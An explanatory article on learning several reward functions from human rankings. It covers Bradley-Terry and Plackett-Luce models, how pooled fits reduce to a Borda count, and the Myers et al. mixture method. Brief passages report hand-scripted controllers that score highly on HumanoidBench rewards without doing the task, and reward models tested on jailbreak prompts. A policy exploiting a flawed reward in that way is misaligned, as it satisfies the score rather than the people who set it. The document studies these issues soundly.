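# Multi-modal reward learning: modelling people who act validly in different ways

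## What is a reward function, and what does it mean for one to have several modes?

A reward function gives a piece of behaviour a number, which is higher the more people want that behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. This training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. Engineers can write a reward function by hand, but for tasks such as driving or putting away groceries they often learn it from people, by watching what people do or asking what they prefer. Most methods for this assume that everyone's answers come from the same function.

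Multi-modal reward learning gives up that assumption. People can do the same task in different and equally acceptable ways, so data from several people, or from one person on several days, may come from several reward functions at once. Each of those functions is a mode. (Elsewhere in machine learning "multi-modal" often refers to models that handle both images and text, which is a separate subject.)

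### Trajectories, features and weights

A reward function scores a trajectory, which is a sequence of states and actions:

ξ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T, a_T)

Each s is a state, a description of the world complete enough to predict what happens next. For a robot arm, the state would include the positions and speeds of the arm and the objects around it. Each a is the action the robot chose in that state. One complete run of a robot putting an object on a shelf is one trajectory.

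A raw trajectory is a long list of numbers, most of which don't matter, so most methods first reduce it to a short list of features, written Φ(ξ). In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) recorded a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, placing a banana on one of three shelves in 351 slightly different ways. They described each run with 13 features. Three mark which shelf the robot chose, one marks whether it avoided knocking anything off, and the rest describe its speed, where it gripped the banana and where on the shelf it put the banana down.

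The reward is then a weighted sum of the features:

R(ξ) = w·Φ(ξ) = w₁Φ₁(ξ) + w₂Φ₂(ξ) + … + w_nΦ_n(ξ)

The features are the same for everybody, but the weights w differ between people, so a method has to learn the weights. If someone's weights are 2 for the bottom shelf, 1 for dropping nothing and 0 for the rest, placing an object on the bottom shelf scores 3 if they drop nothing and 2 if they drop something.

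If a weighted sum has speed as its only speed feature, the best speed is always either the fastest or the slowest available, so the model can't represent a person who likes a moderate pace. The usual remedy is to add features. Myers and colleagues measured speed y on a scale from 0 to 1 and also included y(1 − y), which is largest at one half, so a large weight on that term represents a preference for moderate speed. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, defend linear rewards partly because the features can supply the curvature while the weights stay easy to interpret, but somebody has to think of the right features beforehand. In language models, the network supplies them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the reward of an answer as a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers that a model such as LLaMA 7B uses to represent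 a question and its answer.

### Why learn the reward from people

Writing down the weights is hard. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as their example. A driver trades off following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but did not believe they could confidently state how much each of these should count. They instead let a person drive and inferred the weights from the driving.

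Experts still design rewards largely by trial and error, as Shi and Knox point out, and the resulting rewards can give high scores to unintended behaviour. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh examined the built-in rewards for walking and crawling in HumanoidBench, a set of simulated tasks for humanoid robots. They scripted one controller that hopped while facing backwards and another that rocked in place, and both earned at least 75% of the available reward.

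Two of the same researchers also watched videos of trained robots and rated whether each robot had done the task and whether it had done it the way they expected. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 on the first question and 0.54 on the second. There were only two raters, and a low correlation can come from noise as easily as from a difference in taste. Still, the result fits the everyday observation that people agree more on whether the banana is on the shelf than on how the robot should have put it there.

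### Three kinds of data

A demonstration is a trajectory that a person produces by driving the car or steering the robot. Inferring a reward function from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. Demonstrations carry a lot of information because they show the person's choice at every moment, but *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes two weaknesses. Robot arms with many joints are hard to steer well, and people do not always act the way they would like a machine to act. As evidence of the second weakness, Bıyık cites work by Basu and colleagues suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

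A pairwise comparison requires much less of the person, who watches two trajectories and picks the better one. This takes no skill at the task. Comparisons are popular with language models for a similar reason, since Liu and colleagues note that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The drawback is that each comparison provides at most one bit of information.

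A ranking asks the person to put K trajectories in order from best to worst. Participants in the study by Myers and colleagues saw six video clips at a time and clicked on them in order of preference, starting with their favourite. Six clips have 720 possible orders, so one ranking can provide up to about 9.5 bits of information, and it determines fifteen pairwise comparisons. Because all fifteen come from the same person in the same frame of mind, a learner can see which preferences go together. This matters a great deal when there are several reward functions to learn, but hardly at all when there is only one.

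People also give other kinds of feedback, such as ratings and physical corrections, which researchers often convert into one of these three. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) treats many kinds of feedback as orderings. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) converts even a demonstration into a comparison, by ranking the person's trajectory above one from a random policy.

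### From rewards to answers

Nobody answers such questions with perfect consistency, so a method needs a formula that turns rewards into probabilities of answers. For two options the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Say A has reward 2 and B has reward 1. Then e² is about 7.39 and e¹ about 2.72, so the person picks A with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. A gap of 3 between the rewards raises this to 0.95, and a gap of zero lowers it to 0.5. Rewards of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, because only the difference enters the formula. Comparisons therefore cannot determine the zero point of a reward function.

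A person's choices don't show how careful the person is separately from how strongly they feel. Bıyık multiplies every reward by a "rationality coefficient", which is high for people who rarely choose the worse option. Doubling that coefficient changes the choice probabilities exactly as doubling all the weights would. Myers and colleagues leave the coefficient out, so the size of their weights reflects both carefulness and strength of feeling.

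The Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea to rankings. The person picks a favourite from all K trajectories, then a favourite from those that remain, and so on, each time with probability proportional to the exponential of the reward:

P(ξ₁, then ξ₂, …, then ξ_K) = ∏ᵢ e^R(ξᵢ) / (e^R(ξᵢ) + e^R(ξᵢ₊₁) + … + e^R(ξ_K))

With K = 2 this is the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose three options, A, B and C, have rewards 2, 1 and 0. The person puts A first with probability 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.67, then B ahead of C with probability 2.72 / 3.72 = 0.73, so the order A, B, C has probability 0.67 × 0.73, about 0.49. The reverse order, C, B, A, has probability 0.09 × 0.27, about 0.024, so even a person whose reward function never changes will rank the options in exactly the reverse of their preferences about one time in forty.

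### The banana and the three shelves

For the example of the robot with the banana, Myers and colleagues described each shelf to their participants. The middle shelf is for fruit, but it is full, and the robot may knock other fruit off. The top shelf has some space but usually holds cooked meals. The bottom shelf has plenty of room but holds toys. They also told participants that no single choice was correct.

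Two sensible people could disagree here. One mostly wants to avoid a mess and does not mind a banana among the toys. The other wants fruit kept with fruit, even at the risk of a spill, and considers the toy shelf the worst place in the kitchen for food. The rewards below are invented to illustrate these two people's preferences.

| Shelf | Situation | Reward, first user | Reward, second user |
|---|---|---|---|
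| Top | Some space, cooked meals | 1 | 1 |
| Middle | Fruit, full | 0 | 2 |
| Bottom | Lots of space, toys | 2 | 0 |

The first user's most likely ranking is bottom, top, middle, and the second user's is middle, top, bottom. The Stanford lecture slides on this work by Zhang, Sobol Mark and colleagues, *Meta reward learning; Multimodal rewards*, also show two users whose rankings of the trajectories are exact opposites. Each ranking follows from a coherent set of weights, and no further fact about bananas or shelves would show either person to be mistaken. But by the arithmetic above, the ranking bottom, top, middle has a probability of 0.49 under the first reward function and 0.02 under the second, so the first user's considered opinion looks like a rare error when judged by the second user's reward.

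A multi-modal reward keeps both sets of weights. In general, it consists of M reward functions, R_m(ξ) = w_m·Φ(ξ), each with a mixing weight α_m, which is the share of the data that comes from that function. The probability of an answer is the average of its Plackett-Luce probabilities under the M functions, weighted by α_m. Myers and colleagues call each function an "expert", which is a little misleading because one person can supply several.

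Having several modes differs from having one reward function with several high points. Bıyık explains the difference with a left turn across traffic, where a truck hides an oncoming car. An aggressive driver speeds up and clears the junction in time. A timid one creeps forward and brakes hard when the car appears. Both avoid a crash, but a driver who does something in between may not. A single nonlinear reward can rate both manoeuvres well above the crash, but it must rank one above the other, so the order is either aggressive, timid, crash or timid, aggressive, crash. If the data contain plenty of both orders, two functions can account for the disagreement, while a single function can only treat it as noise.

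### Where several modes come from

The most obvious source of multiple modes is differences between people. Bıyık's thesis gives a real example from Tosser, a simulated task in which a robot hits a falling capsule towards one of two baskets. Most users wanted the capsule in the far basket and considered the near one second best. Three users preferred the near basket. Others wanted the far basket but ranked a throw that went far enough and missed both baskets above one that landed in the near basket, because the miss was at least an attempt at the right one. They had no instructions on how to value a failed attempt.

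One person can also hold different preferences in different circumstances. A common example, from Myers and colleagues, is a usually timid driver who drives more aggressively when in a hurry. In Bıyık's version, the change has a visible cause. Another car cuts in, and a calm driver becomes competitive for the next stretch of road. Such changes are plausible, but Bıyık's team did not detect them in its data. When it fitted two sets of driving weights to each participant, the two sets did not differ significantly within individuals. Differences between participants were clearer. They varied widely in how much they cared about keeping to the centre of the lane and away from the road's edge, but agreed closely about speed and avoiding collisions.

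Finally, one person may be teaching more than one task. Myers and colleagues deliberately created this case in LunarLander, a simple simulation of a spacecraft with thrusters. Each set of trajectories a participant ranked came with one of two instructions, either to land gently on the pad or to keep the craft flying as long as possible. The instruction was chosen at random, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The learning algorithm received the rankings but not the instructions. The same person could therefore rank a flight highly under one instruction and poorly under the other without having changed their mind.

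### Why not sort the data first?

When data mixes several reward functions, the natural fix is to separate the data and fit one function to each part. This can work if each piece of data is labelled. In the LunarLander experiment, for example, the algorithm would have had two ordinary problems to solve if the experimenters had given it the instruction behind each ranking. Usually nobody has recorded such labels, so people use one of two substitutes.

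Sorting by person is easier, because the data often records who gave each answer. But it turns a hundred people who fall into two camps into a hundred separate learning problems, each with a hundredth of the answers, and one person's rankings can't be used to learn about others in the same camp. It also fails when one person has two modes, as with the timid driver in a hurry and the LunarLander participants, because both modes are grouped together.

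To sort people by a hand-made label, someone has to know the modes before learning them. For the banana, one could group people by favourite shelf. For driving, as Myers and colleagues observe, it is unclear what should count as aggressive and what as timid, and the labeller's choice of where to draw the line enters the data as if it were a fact about the drivers. Even the shelf label can mislead, because it puts everyone who chooses the bottom shelf in one group, though they may disagree about how fast the arm should move or where it should grip the banana.

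## What goes wrong when one reward is fitted to people who want different things?

Suppose a robot has to cross a hall. Half of its users want it to keep one metre to the left of the centre line, and the other half want it one metre to the right. If x is the robot's distance in metres to the right of the line, the first group's reward is −(x + 1)², which is highest at x = −1, and the second group's is −(x − 1)². A learner shows users pairs of crossings at x = −1, 0 and 1, asks which they prefer, pools the answers and fits one reward to them with the Bradley-Terry model.

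| Position | Left-hand users | Right-hand users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = −1 | 0 | −4 | −2 |
| x = 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| x = 1 | −4 | 0 | −2 |

When the choice is between the middle and the right, the middle's reward is 3 higher for a left-hand user, who picks it with probability 0.953, and 1 lower for a right-hand user, who picks it with probability 0.269. In the pooled data, the middle is therefore chosen over the right (0.953 + 0.269)/2 = 61.1% of the time. By symmetry, it is chosen over the left equally often, and each side is chosen over the other half the time. A single reward can reproduce these rates if it puts the middle ln(0.611/0.389) = 0.45 above either side, so the fitted reward is about −0.45x². A robot that maximises this reward always goes down the middle, which is every user's second choice.

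Checking the fit could not reveal the problem, because the fitted reward matches all three pooled frequencies exactly. It describes a single person who slightly prefers the middle, and the hall has no such user. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call this invented person a "mythical user" in *Distortion of AI Alignment*.

Whether the result is bad depends on what else the robot could have done. If one crossing has to serve everybody, the middle is a good choice, since it has the highest average reward. But if the robot crosses for one user at a time, it could give each of them a reward of 0, so pooling lowers every user's reward by 1 on every crossing.

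### A puddle in the middle

A reward fitted to people's pooled answers can rank the middle last if the middle is bad enough, whereas averaging the positions −1 and 1 would give the middle however bad it is. For example, if a puddle at x = 0 lowers everyone's reward there by 4, to −5, left-hand users pick the middle over the right with probability 0.269, and right-hand users with probability 0.007. The middle then wins only 13.8% of the pooled answers, and the fitted reward puts it last.

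A robot that maximises the fitted reward then does what the larger group wants on every crossing. If 60% of users are left-hand users, users choose left over right in 59.6% of answers, and the robot always goes left. It would also always go left if the share were 51%. The fitted rewards of the two sides may be very close, but Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that strong optimisation turns a small gap in reward into a large change in behaviour.

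Even the protection against the puddle depends on giving each position its own score. Suppose instead that the robot can cross at any whole number of metres from −3 to 3, and the reward is a weighted sum of only two features, x and x². If the groups are equal and the learner asks about every pair equally often, the best fit is a parabola that peaks at x = 0, where the puddle is. Both groups dislike the far edges of the hall so much that those comparisons dominate the fit, and a parabola that falls towards both edges cannot also dip in the middle. The robot therefore walks through the puddle, although every user prefers both x = −1 and x = 1. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and others showing that linear rewards can fail this way more generally. For a broad family of fitting methods that includes Bradley-Terry, there are sets of options and people for which the fitted reward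 reverses a unanimous preference.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

The learner in the hall isn't told which side each user prefers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but is not an input to the learned reward. Other examples are the instruction behind each LunarLander ranking, the day of the week if people's preferences vary with it, and the momentary lapses that make someone choose the worse option.

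They proved that a pooled Bradley-Terry fit deals with hidden context by applying an old voting rule. In an election with ranked ballots, a candidate's Borda count is the number of times a voter places that candidate above a rival. For a set A of options, Siththaranjan and colleagues define it as an average probability:

BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ_b P(a preferred to b)

The sum runs over all the options, and a's comparison with itself counts as one half. In the dry hall the middle has a Borda count of 0.574 and each side has 0.463. The theorem assumes unlimited answers, spread equally over all pairs, and a separate score for each option. The fitted reward of a is then higher than that of b exactly when a has the higher Borda count.

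The proof rests on what it means for a fit to be the best one. At the best fit, no small change to any option's score can make the data more probable. Setting the derivative for option a to zero gives

Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c P(a preferred to c)

where r is the fitted reward and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The left side is how often the model predicts that a will win against the whole field, and the right side is how often it does win. Now imagine giving an option some score t. Its predicted win rate against the field rises with t, and the rule that turns t into a win rate is the same for every option. An option that wins more often must therefore have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose result Bradley and Terry later rediscovered.

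The Borda count can rank an option first even when a majority prefers a different one. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, option A has a reward of 10 for 60% of people and 0 for the rest, option B has a reward of 3 for 90% and 1 for the rest, and option C has a reward of 2 for everyone. If people answer without error, A beats both B and C by 60% to 40% and has by far the highest average reward. But the pooled fit ranks B first, with a Borda count of 0.60 to A's 0.57, because B beats C by 90% to 10%.

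An option's Borda count also depends on what the learner compares it with. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three options, where two equally sized groups disagree about which is best. When the third option rises from 2% to 4% of the options the learner samples, the other two swap places in the ranking. The calculation already assumes unlimited data, so collecting more would not help.

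To see how often this could matter, they estimated rewards for groups with different political leanings on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, then calculated how a single reward fitted to all the groups together would rank the options. Changing how often each option appears could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top choice for 136. In half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling from some options to others was enough to change the ranking. Nobody actually made these comparisons, so the figures show what people's stated opinions would imply if people chose as the model assumes. They still suggest that whoever chooses the pairs has some influence over whose preference wins.

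### Strength of feeling

A choice that affects many people is usually judged by the average of their rewards. Suppose 60% of users value A at 1.0 and B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. The average is 0.6 for A and 0.94 for B, because choosing A over B gives each majority user 0.1 more and each minority user 1 less. But if everyone reliably names the option they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons, and a single reward fitted to all of them ranks A above B.

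Siththaranjan and colleagues make the same point with an imagined chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their answers train the chatbot to leave the subject out. The majority then has slightly less to read, but poorer students may miss information they need to afford college.

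When people answer without error, an option's Borda count is the average of its percentiles in their rankings. Intensity is lost because a percentile depends on how many options a person ranks below this one, not on how much less the person likes them.

The result in the 60/40 example depends on people answering without error. With ordinary Bradley-Terry noise, the majority would pick A only 52% of the time, because they hardly care, and the minority would pick it 27% of the time. A would then win 42% of the pooled answers, and B would come first, as it does in the averages. People make more errors when they care less, so the errors carry information about how strongly they feel. If every reward is multiplied by the "rationality coefficient" that Bıyık uses for carefulness, A wins only when the coefficient exceeds about 16.

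Gölz and colleagues measure the general loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average reward divided by the average reward a method achieves. As Halpern and colleagues summarise the result, when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the worst-case distortion of a pooled fit grows at least in proportion to the rationality coefficient. If each person answers only one question, every other method has such growth too, though the best can roughly halve it.

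Pooling can also favour a bland option. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of readers value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third value short summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and long ones at 0. The last third value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, but medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons with either, so the pooled reward ranks them first. Unlike the middle option in the hall example, they have the lowest average.

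Average reward has a drawback too, since it gives the most influence to whoever has the most extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, and someone could coherently prefer the Borda count for that reason. But developers who fit a pooled reward have usually not considered the choice, and may believe they are estimating an average.

### Why the average is out of reach

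Shirali and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can fit the average reward to pooled data that doesn't record who gave which answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already shown this for people who answer without error, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang for people who follow the Bradley-Terry model. The newer proof covers any model in which the probability of an answer changes smoothly with the rewards.

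In one hypothetical population, everybody is nearly indifferent between A and B and picks A with probability 0.52, which corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.08 for A. In another, 60% of people pick A with probability 0.84 and the other 40% pick it with probability 0.04. These two groups' reward advantages for A are 1.66 and −3.18, so on average A is worse than B by 0.28. Both populations choose A exactly 52% of the time. If each person answers only once, a million answers from one population look just like a million from the other, so any method must rank A and B the same way for both.

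One of the proofs by Shirali and colleagues shows that no fixed number of anonymous answers is enough to rank options by average reward. If all the rewards in any population are multiplied by 1,000 and 999 indifferent people are added for each original member, the average reward of every option stays the same, but at least 99.9% of the answers are now coin tosses. Using a larger multiplier, and adding more indifferent people to match, can bring that share as close to 100% as one likes.

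The solution is to record which answers come from the same person. If each member of the two populations above answered the same question twice, the nearly indifferent people would give the same answer both times about 50% of the time, and people in the divided population would do so about 81% of the time. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) shows that the number of repeats a learner needs in the worst case grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average reward that the learner has to detect.

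That is encouraging, but their model assumes that a person answers independently each time a question is repeated, whereas a real person may remember the first answer and give it again. Many datasets also have few answers per person. Aiyer and Shao cite a dataset of 240,000 votes from 90,000 users of LM Arena, a website where people compare language models.

### Reasons to answer dishonestly

Under the Borda count, a voter can sometimes gain by ranking a strong rival last. In the banana example, imagine that 60% of users rank the shelves bottom, top, middle, while 40% rank them top, middle, bottom. If everyone answers honestly and without error, the top shelf wins. It beats the middle shelf in 100% of answers and the bottom shelf in 40%, for a total of 1.4, while the bottom shelf beats each of the others in 60%, for a total of 1.2. If the majority instead claims that the top shelf is the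 worst, the top shelf's total falls to 0.8 and the majority's favourite, the bottom shelf, wins with its total still at 1.2. Slightly more than a third of the majority would need to lie for this to work.

Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore warn that annotators have an incentive to misreport. The incentive exists in principle, but acting on it requires a fair idea of how others will answer and enough influence to change the result. A paid annotator who never uses the finished system may have no reason to try. Misreporting is more likely when a small, organised group supplies much of the data and cares about the outcome.

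*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists explicit modelling of people's differences among the possible defences against manipulation. That may help against some attacks, but it does not remove the incentive to lie. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examined two methods designed for people with diverse preferences and found that labellers can gain by lying under both. With one of them, a single dishonest labeller can ruin the result for everyone by pretending to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody. They also proved that any method under which lying never helps a labeller achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of labellers. Manipulation is therefore a problem whenever preferences are combined, and is only a weak argument for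 learning several rewards.

### When one reward is enough

A single reward takes less data to learn than several. With the 13 features that Myers and colleagues used in their banana task, one reward has 13 weights to learn, while two rewards have 26 and a mixing weight. With two rewards, the learner must also work out which answers belong together. Shirali and colleagues mention the extra computing and storage needed to train and keep a model for each type of user.

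The pooled reward did rather well in another of their experiments. They relabelled a set of chatbot conversations as if three types of user had judged them, one preferring long texts, one short and one medium. A reward model trained on anonymous answers agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. A model trained only on labels that all three types agreed on reached 93.9%, but it needed answers from every type on every pair. The case for pooling is strongest when data is scarce, because more answers reduce the random error in a pooled fit but not the error from pooling itself. Even a good estimate of the average can be a poor guide to what any one user wants.

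Small differences between people also do little harm. If the two groups in the hall wanted x = −0.1 and x = 0.1, going down the middle would lower each user's reward by 0.01. Averaging people's answers is also almost the same as averaging their rewards when the gaps in reward are small, because the logistic curve is nearly straight there. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that larger differences are harmless too if they are equally large and equally random for every option. The hall example doesn't meet that condition, because people agree about the middle but disagree about the sides.

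But the differences have to be small for everyone. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, 90% of people prefer one response by 0.5, and the other 10% find it offensive, which lowers its reward for them by 10.5. The pooled fit ranks the offensive response higher, although its average reward is lower.

A single reward can also fit people who want different things in different circumstances, as long as the circumstances are among its inputs. For example, a driver who is timid except when in a hurry needs only one reward function if "in a hurry" is a feature. Siththaranjan and colleagues ran into this effect by accident while preparing to study an Anthropic dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs of chatbot responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The requests in the two parts were so different that a model trained on both could predict from the request which standard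 applied. To hide the context, they had to use GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data by the opposite standard.

Pooling made the model more likely to prefer harmful responses. The models were tested on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are requests written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A model trained on harmlessness alone preferred the harmful response in 3.7% of pairs, and the pooled model did so in 25.1%. But on ordinary requests, the harmlessness model was no better than chance at picking the more helpful response, doing so 49.5% of the time, against 68.2% for the pooled model. This defence works when someone can identify the relevant circumstance and record it, both in training and in use. It doesn't help with differences of taste that can't be detected from the input.

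People sometimes need a compromise. A robot sharing a hall with many people can make only one crossing at a time. Shirali and colleagues add cases where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste, and where the system cannot know what type of user it is serving. The Borda count has some merit here because, as Halpern and colleagues describe it, it favours broadly acceptable options over those that a narrow majority loves.

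*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues against any single aggregated reward on the grounds that no way of combining preferences is neutral. It draws on Arrow's theorem, which shows that no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions at once, but concedes that the theorem does not apply directly to reward models. The lack of a neutral method is a good reason to choose one openly, but it doesn't show that combining preferences is wrong, and someone has to combine them when people share a hall.

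The need for a compromise is an argument for a single policy, which doesn't require fitting a single reward to everyone. Shirali and colleagues suggest learning a reward for each type of user, averaging those rewards and training one policy on the result. The robot would still cross the same way for everybody, but its designers would know what each group wanted and could choose how to weigh the groups. With a pooled fit, the Borda count and the choice of comparison pairs have already determined that weighting.

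## How does the method of Myers et al. learn several rewards from rankings?

A designer who wants to weigh several groups openly must first find out what each group wants, usually from data that isn't labelled by group. Myers and colleagues built a method for doing this with robots. It assumes that each ranking came from one of M reward functions, and jointly estimates the M functions and the share of the rankings that each produced.

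### How the model produces a ranking

The model generates a ranking in two steps. It first picks a mode at random, choosing mode m with probability α_m, its mixing weight. It then orders the K trajectories by the Plackett-Luce rule, using that mode's reward. The data show the ranking but not the mode, so the probability of a ranking is a sum over the modes:

P(ξ₁, then ξ₂, …, then ξ_K) = Σ_m α_m ∏ᵢ e^R_m(ξᵢ) / (e^R_m(ξᵢ) + … + e^R_m(ξ_K))

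The unknowns are M lists of feature weights and the M mixing weights, which add up to 1.

The sum is outside the product because one mode applies to a whole ranking. If the model drew a mode separately for each choice, a ranking would give no information about which preferences belong together. The model does draw a mode separately for each ranking, even when the same person gives several. That suits the LunarLander participants, whose instruction could change between rankings, but it doesn't use any record of which rankings came from the same person.

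### One ranking worked by hand

Suppose mode 1 gives the top, middle and bottom shelves rewards of 2, 1 and 0, mode 2 gives them 0, 1 and 2, and the mixing weights are 0.6 and 0.4. Someone ranks the shelves top, middle, bottom. By the Plackett-Luce formula, this order has probability 0.486 under mode 1. Under mode 2 it is the exact reverse of the preferred order, so its probability is only 0.024. The mixture's probability for the ranking is

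0.6 × 0.486 + 0.4 × 0.024 = 0.292 + 0.010 = 0.302

Mode 1 contributes 0.292 of that 0.302, so by Bayes' rule the ranking came from mode 1 with probability 0.97. The same sum for all six orders gives:

| Ranking | Probability under mode 1 | Probability under mode 2 | Chance that it came from mode 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| top, middle, bottom | 0.486 | 0.024 | 0.97 |
| middle, top, bottom | 0.216 | 0.029 | 0.92 |
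| top, bottom, middle | 0.179 | 0.066 | 0.80 |
| bottom, top, middle | 0.066 | 0.179 | 0.36 |
| middle, bottom, top | 0.029 | 0.216 | 0.17 |
| bottom, middle, top | 0.024 | 0.486 | 0.07 |

The order bottom, top, middle isn't the ideal order of either mode, and the model splits it between them, counting it as 36% evidence about mode 1 and 64% about mode 2. A single comparison separates the modes less well than a full ranking. If the learner knew only that someone put the top shelf above the middle one, the chance of mode 1 would rise from 0.60 to 0.80, whereas the full order top, middle, bottom raises it to 0.97.

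### Learning the rewards and sorting the rankings together

In that example the learner already knew both reward functions. In practice it has to work out the rewards and sort the rankings at the same time, and each job depends on the other. Myers and colleagues use Bayesian inference. They begin with a prior, which states how plausible each setting of the unknowns is before any data, and multiply it by the probability of every ranking seen so far:

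P(Θ | rankings) ∝ P(Θ) × ∏_t P(x_t | Q_t, Θ)

Here Θ stands for all the unknowns, Q_t is the t-th set of trajectories, and x_t is the ranking someone gave it. The result is the posterior, which is high wherever the rewards and mixing weights jointly explain the rankings well.

The prior for each feature weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The prior for the mixing weights is uniform, so with two modes, every split from 0:100 to 100:0 is initially equally plausible.

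The normal prior matters most when there are few rankings. If all of a mode's rankings match the order given by some set of feature weights, doubling those weights makes the rankings even more probable, so the best-fitting weights are infinite. The prior prevents this by making very large weights implausible.

The prior also assumes that if two clips differ by 1 on one feature and are otherwise identical, half of all users would choose the clip they like better less than 66% of the time. Whether that is sensible depends on how the designer scales the features. Myers and colleagues treat the prior as system-dependent and able to draw on knowledge of the system.

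### Why 100 short chains

The formula gives the height of the posterior only up to an unknown constant factor, and finding that constant would take an integral over all the unknowns. Metropolis-Hastings, a standard sampling algorithm, needs only ratios of heights, so the constant cancels. It starts at some setting of the unknowns and repeatedly proposes a small random change. If the posterior is higher at the new setting, it moves there. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the new height to the old one, so it accepts a setting 80% as high 80% of the time. In the long run, this path, called a chain, visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

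Myers and colleagues run 100 chains of 200 steps and keep only the last state of each, because a single chain can get stuck near one explanation of the data. The usual practice is instead to run one long chain, discard the early steps and keep a state at regular intervals.

Myers et al. demonstrate this with a small problem. Two items have feature values of 50 and −50, and each of two equally common modes has a single feature weight. The data are two opposite rankings of the items. Weights of 0.1 and −0.1, in either order, explain the data well, giving each ranking a probability of about one half. But if both modes have a weight of 0.1, one of the rankings has a probability of only about 0.00005. To get from one good explanation to the other, both weights have to change sign at nearly the same step, which rarely happens.

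Myers and colleagues compared 100 samples from one chain of 2,000 steps with 100 samples from the ends of 100 chains of 20 steps each. Both approaches took 2,000 steps in total, but the samples from the short chains were spread far more evenly across the two explanations.

In this demonstration the two explanations differ only in how the modes are numbered, so they predict the same rankings, and a chain stuck on one of them would do no harm. The extra chains are more useful when the explanations differ in more than numbering, for instance when a dozen rankings could reflect a disagreement about either shelves or speed. Even then, chains that are too short to cross from one explanation to the other cannot show which is more probable, because the share that ends near each depends partly on where the chains began.

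Swapped numbering also affects how one can summarise the samples. Averaging the first mode's weight over both explanations gives roughly zero, and so does averaging the second's. Myers and colleagues mention the posterior average as a possible estimate, but it makes sense only after one matches the modes across samples. They used the maximum-likelihood estimate instead when they measured how well the method recovers the true weights. Predictions avoid the problem because one can average the probability that each sample gives to a ranking, which doesn't depend on how the modes are numbered.

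### The two test beds

Both test beds use a fixed library of trajectories. For LunarLander, Myers and colleagues generated 10 random linear reward functions, trained a policy on each and recorded 100 flights per policy, 1,000 in total. They described each flight with eight features, including the path length, the time until the flight ended, the final distance from the pad, the final vertical speed and the simulator's own score.

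The Fetch robot's 351 runs cover every combination of three shelves, three speeds, three places to grip the banana and 13 positions on the shelf. Nearly all the runs have the minimum or maximum value of some feature, which Myers and colleagues think may have made a linear reward easier to learn.

The Fetch features also show why recovering the exact weights is harder than predicting answers. Exactly one of the three shelf features equals 1 in every run, so adding 5 to all three shelf weights adds 5 to every reward and doesn't change any answer. Only the prior can distinguish between weights that differ by such a shift, and the weights of each extra mode can be shifted separately. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, every reward in a mixture may have its own ambiguity.

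### Two rewards against one

In the first experiment, Myers and colleagues drew 100 pairs of simulated users from the priors described above and had each pair rank 15 randomly chosen sets of six trajectories. They then fitted one model with a single reward and one with two. They matched each learned reward to the user it fitted best, then measured the error as the squared distance between the learned and true feature weights, summed over both users.

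With two rewards, the error fell as the rankings accumulated. With one reward, the median error stayed roughly level, while the mean rose unsteadily, mostly because of pairs whose weights were far apart.

A single reward could hardly have done well on this measure, because its weights are compared with both users' weights and the error is lowest halfway between the two. With n features and weights drawn from this prior, the halfway point still has an average error of n, half the error from guessing zero for every weight. More encouragingly, the estimates of two rewards improved with only 15 rankings. But the simulated users followed exactly the model that the learner assumes, which real people may not.

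Myers and colleagues also compared a mixture of two rewards with a single-reward baseline on rankings from their user studies. They fitted both to 15 rankings from each LunarLander participant or pair of Fetch participants, then measured the average log-probability of 10 further rankings.

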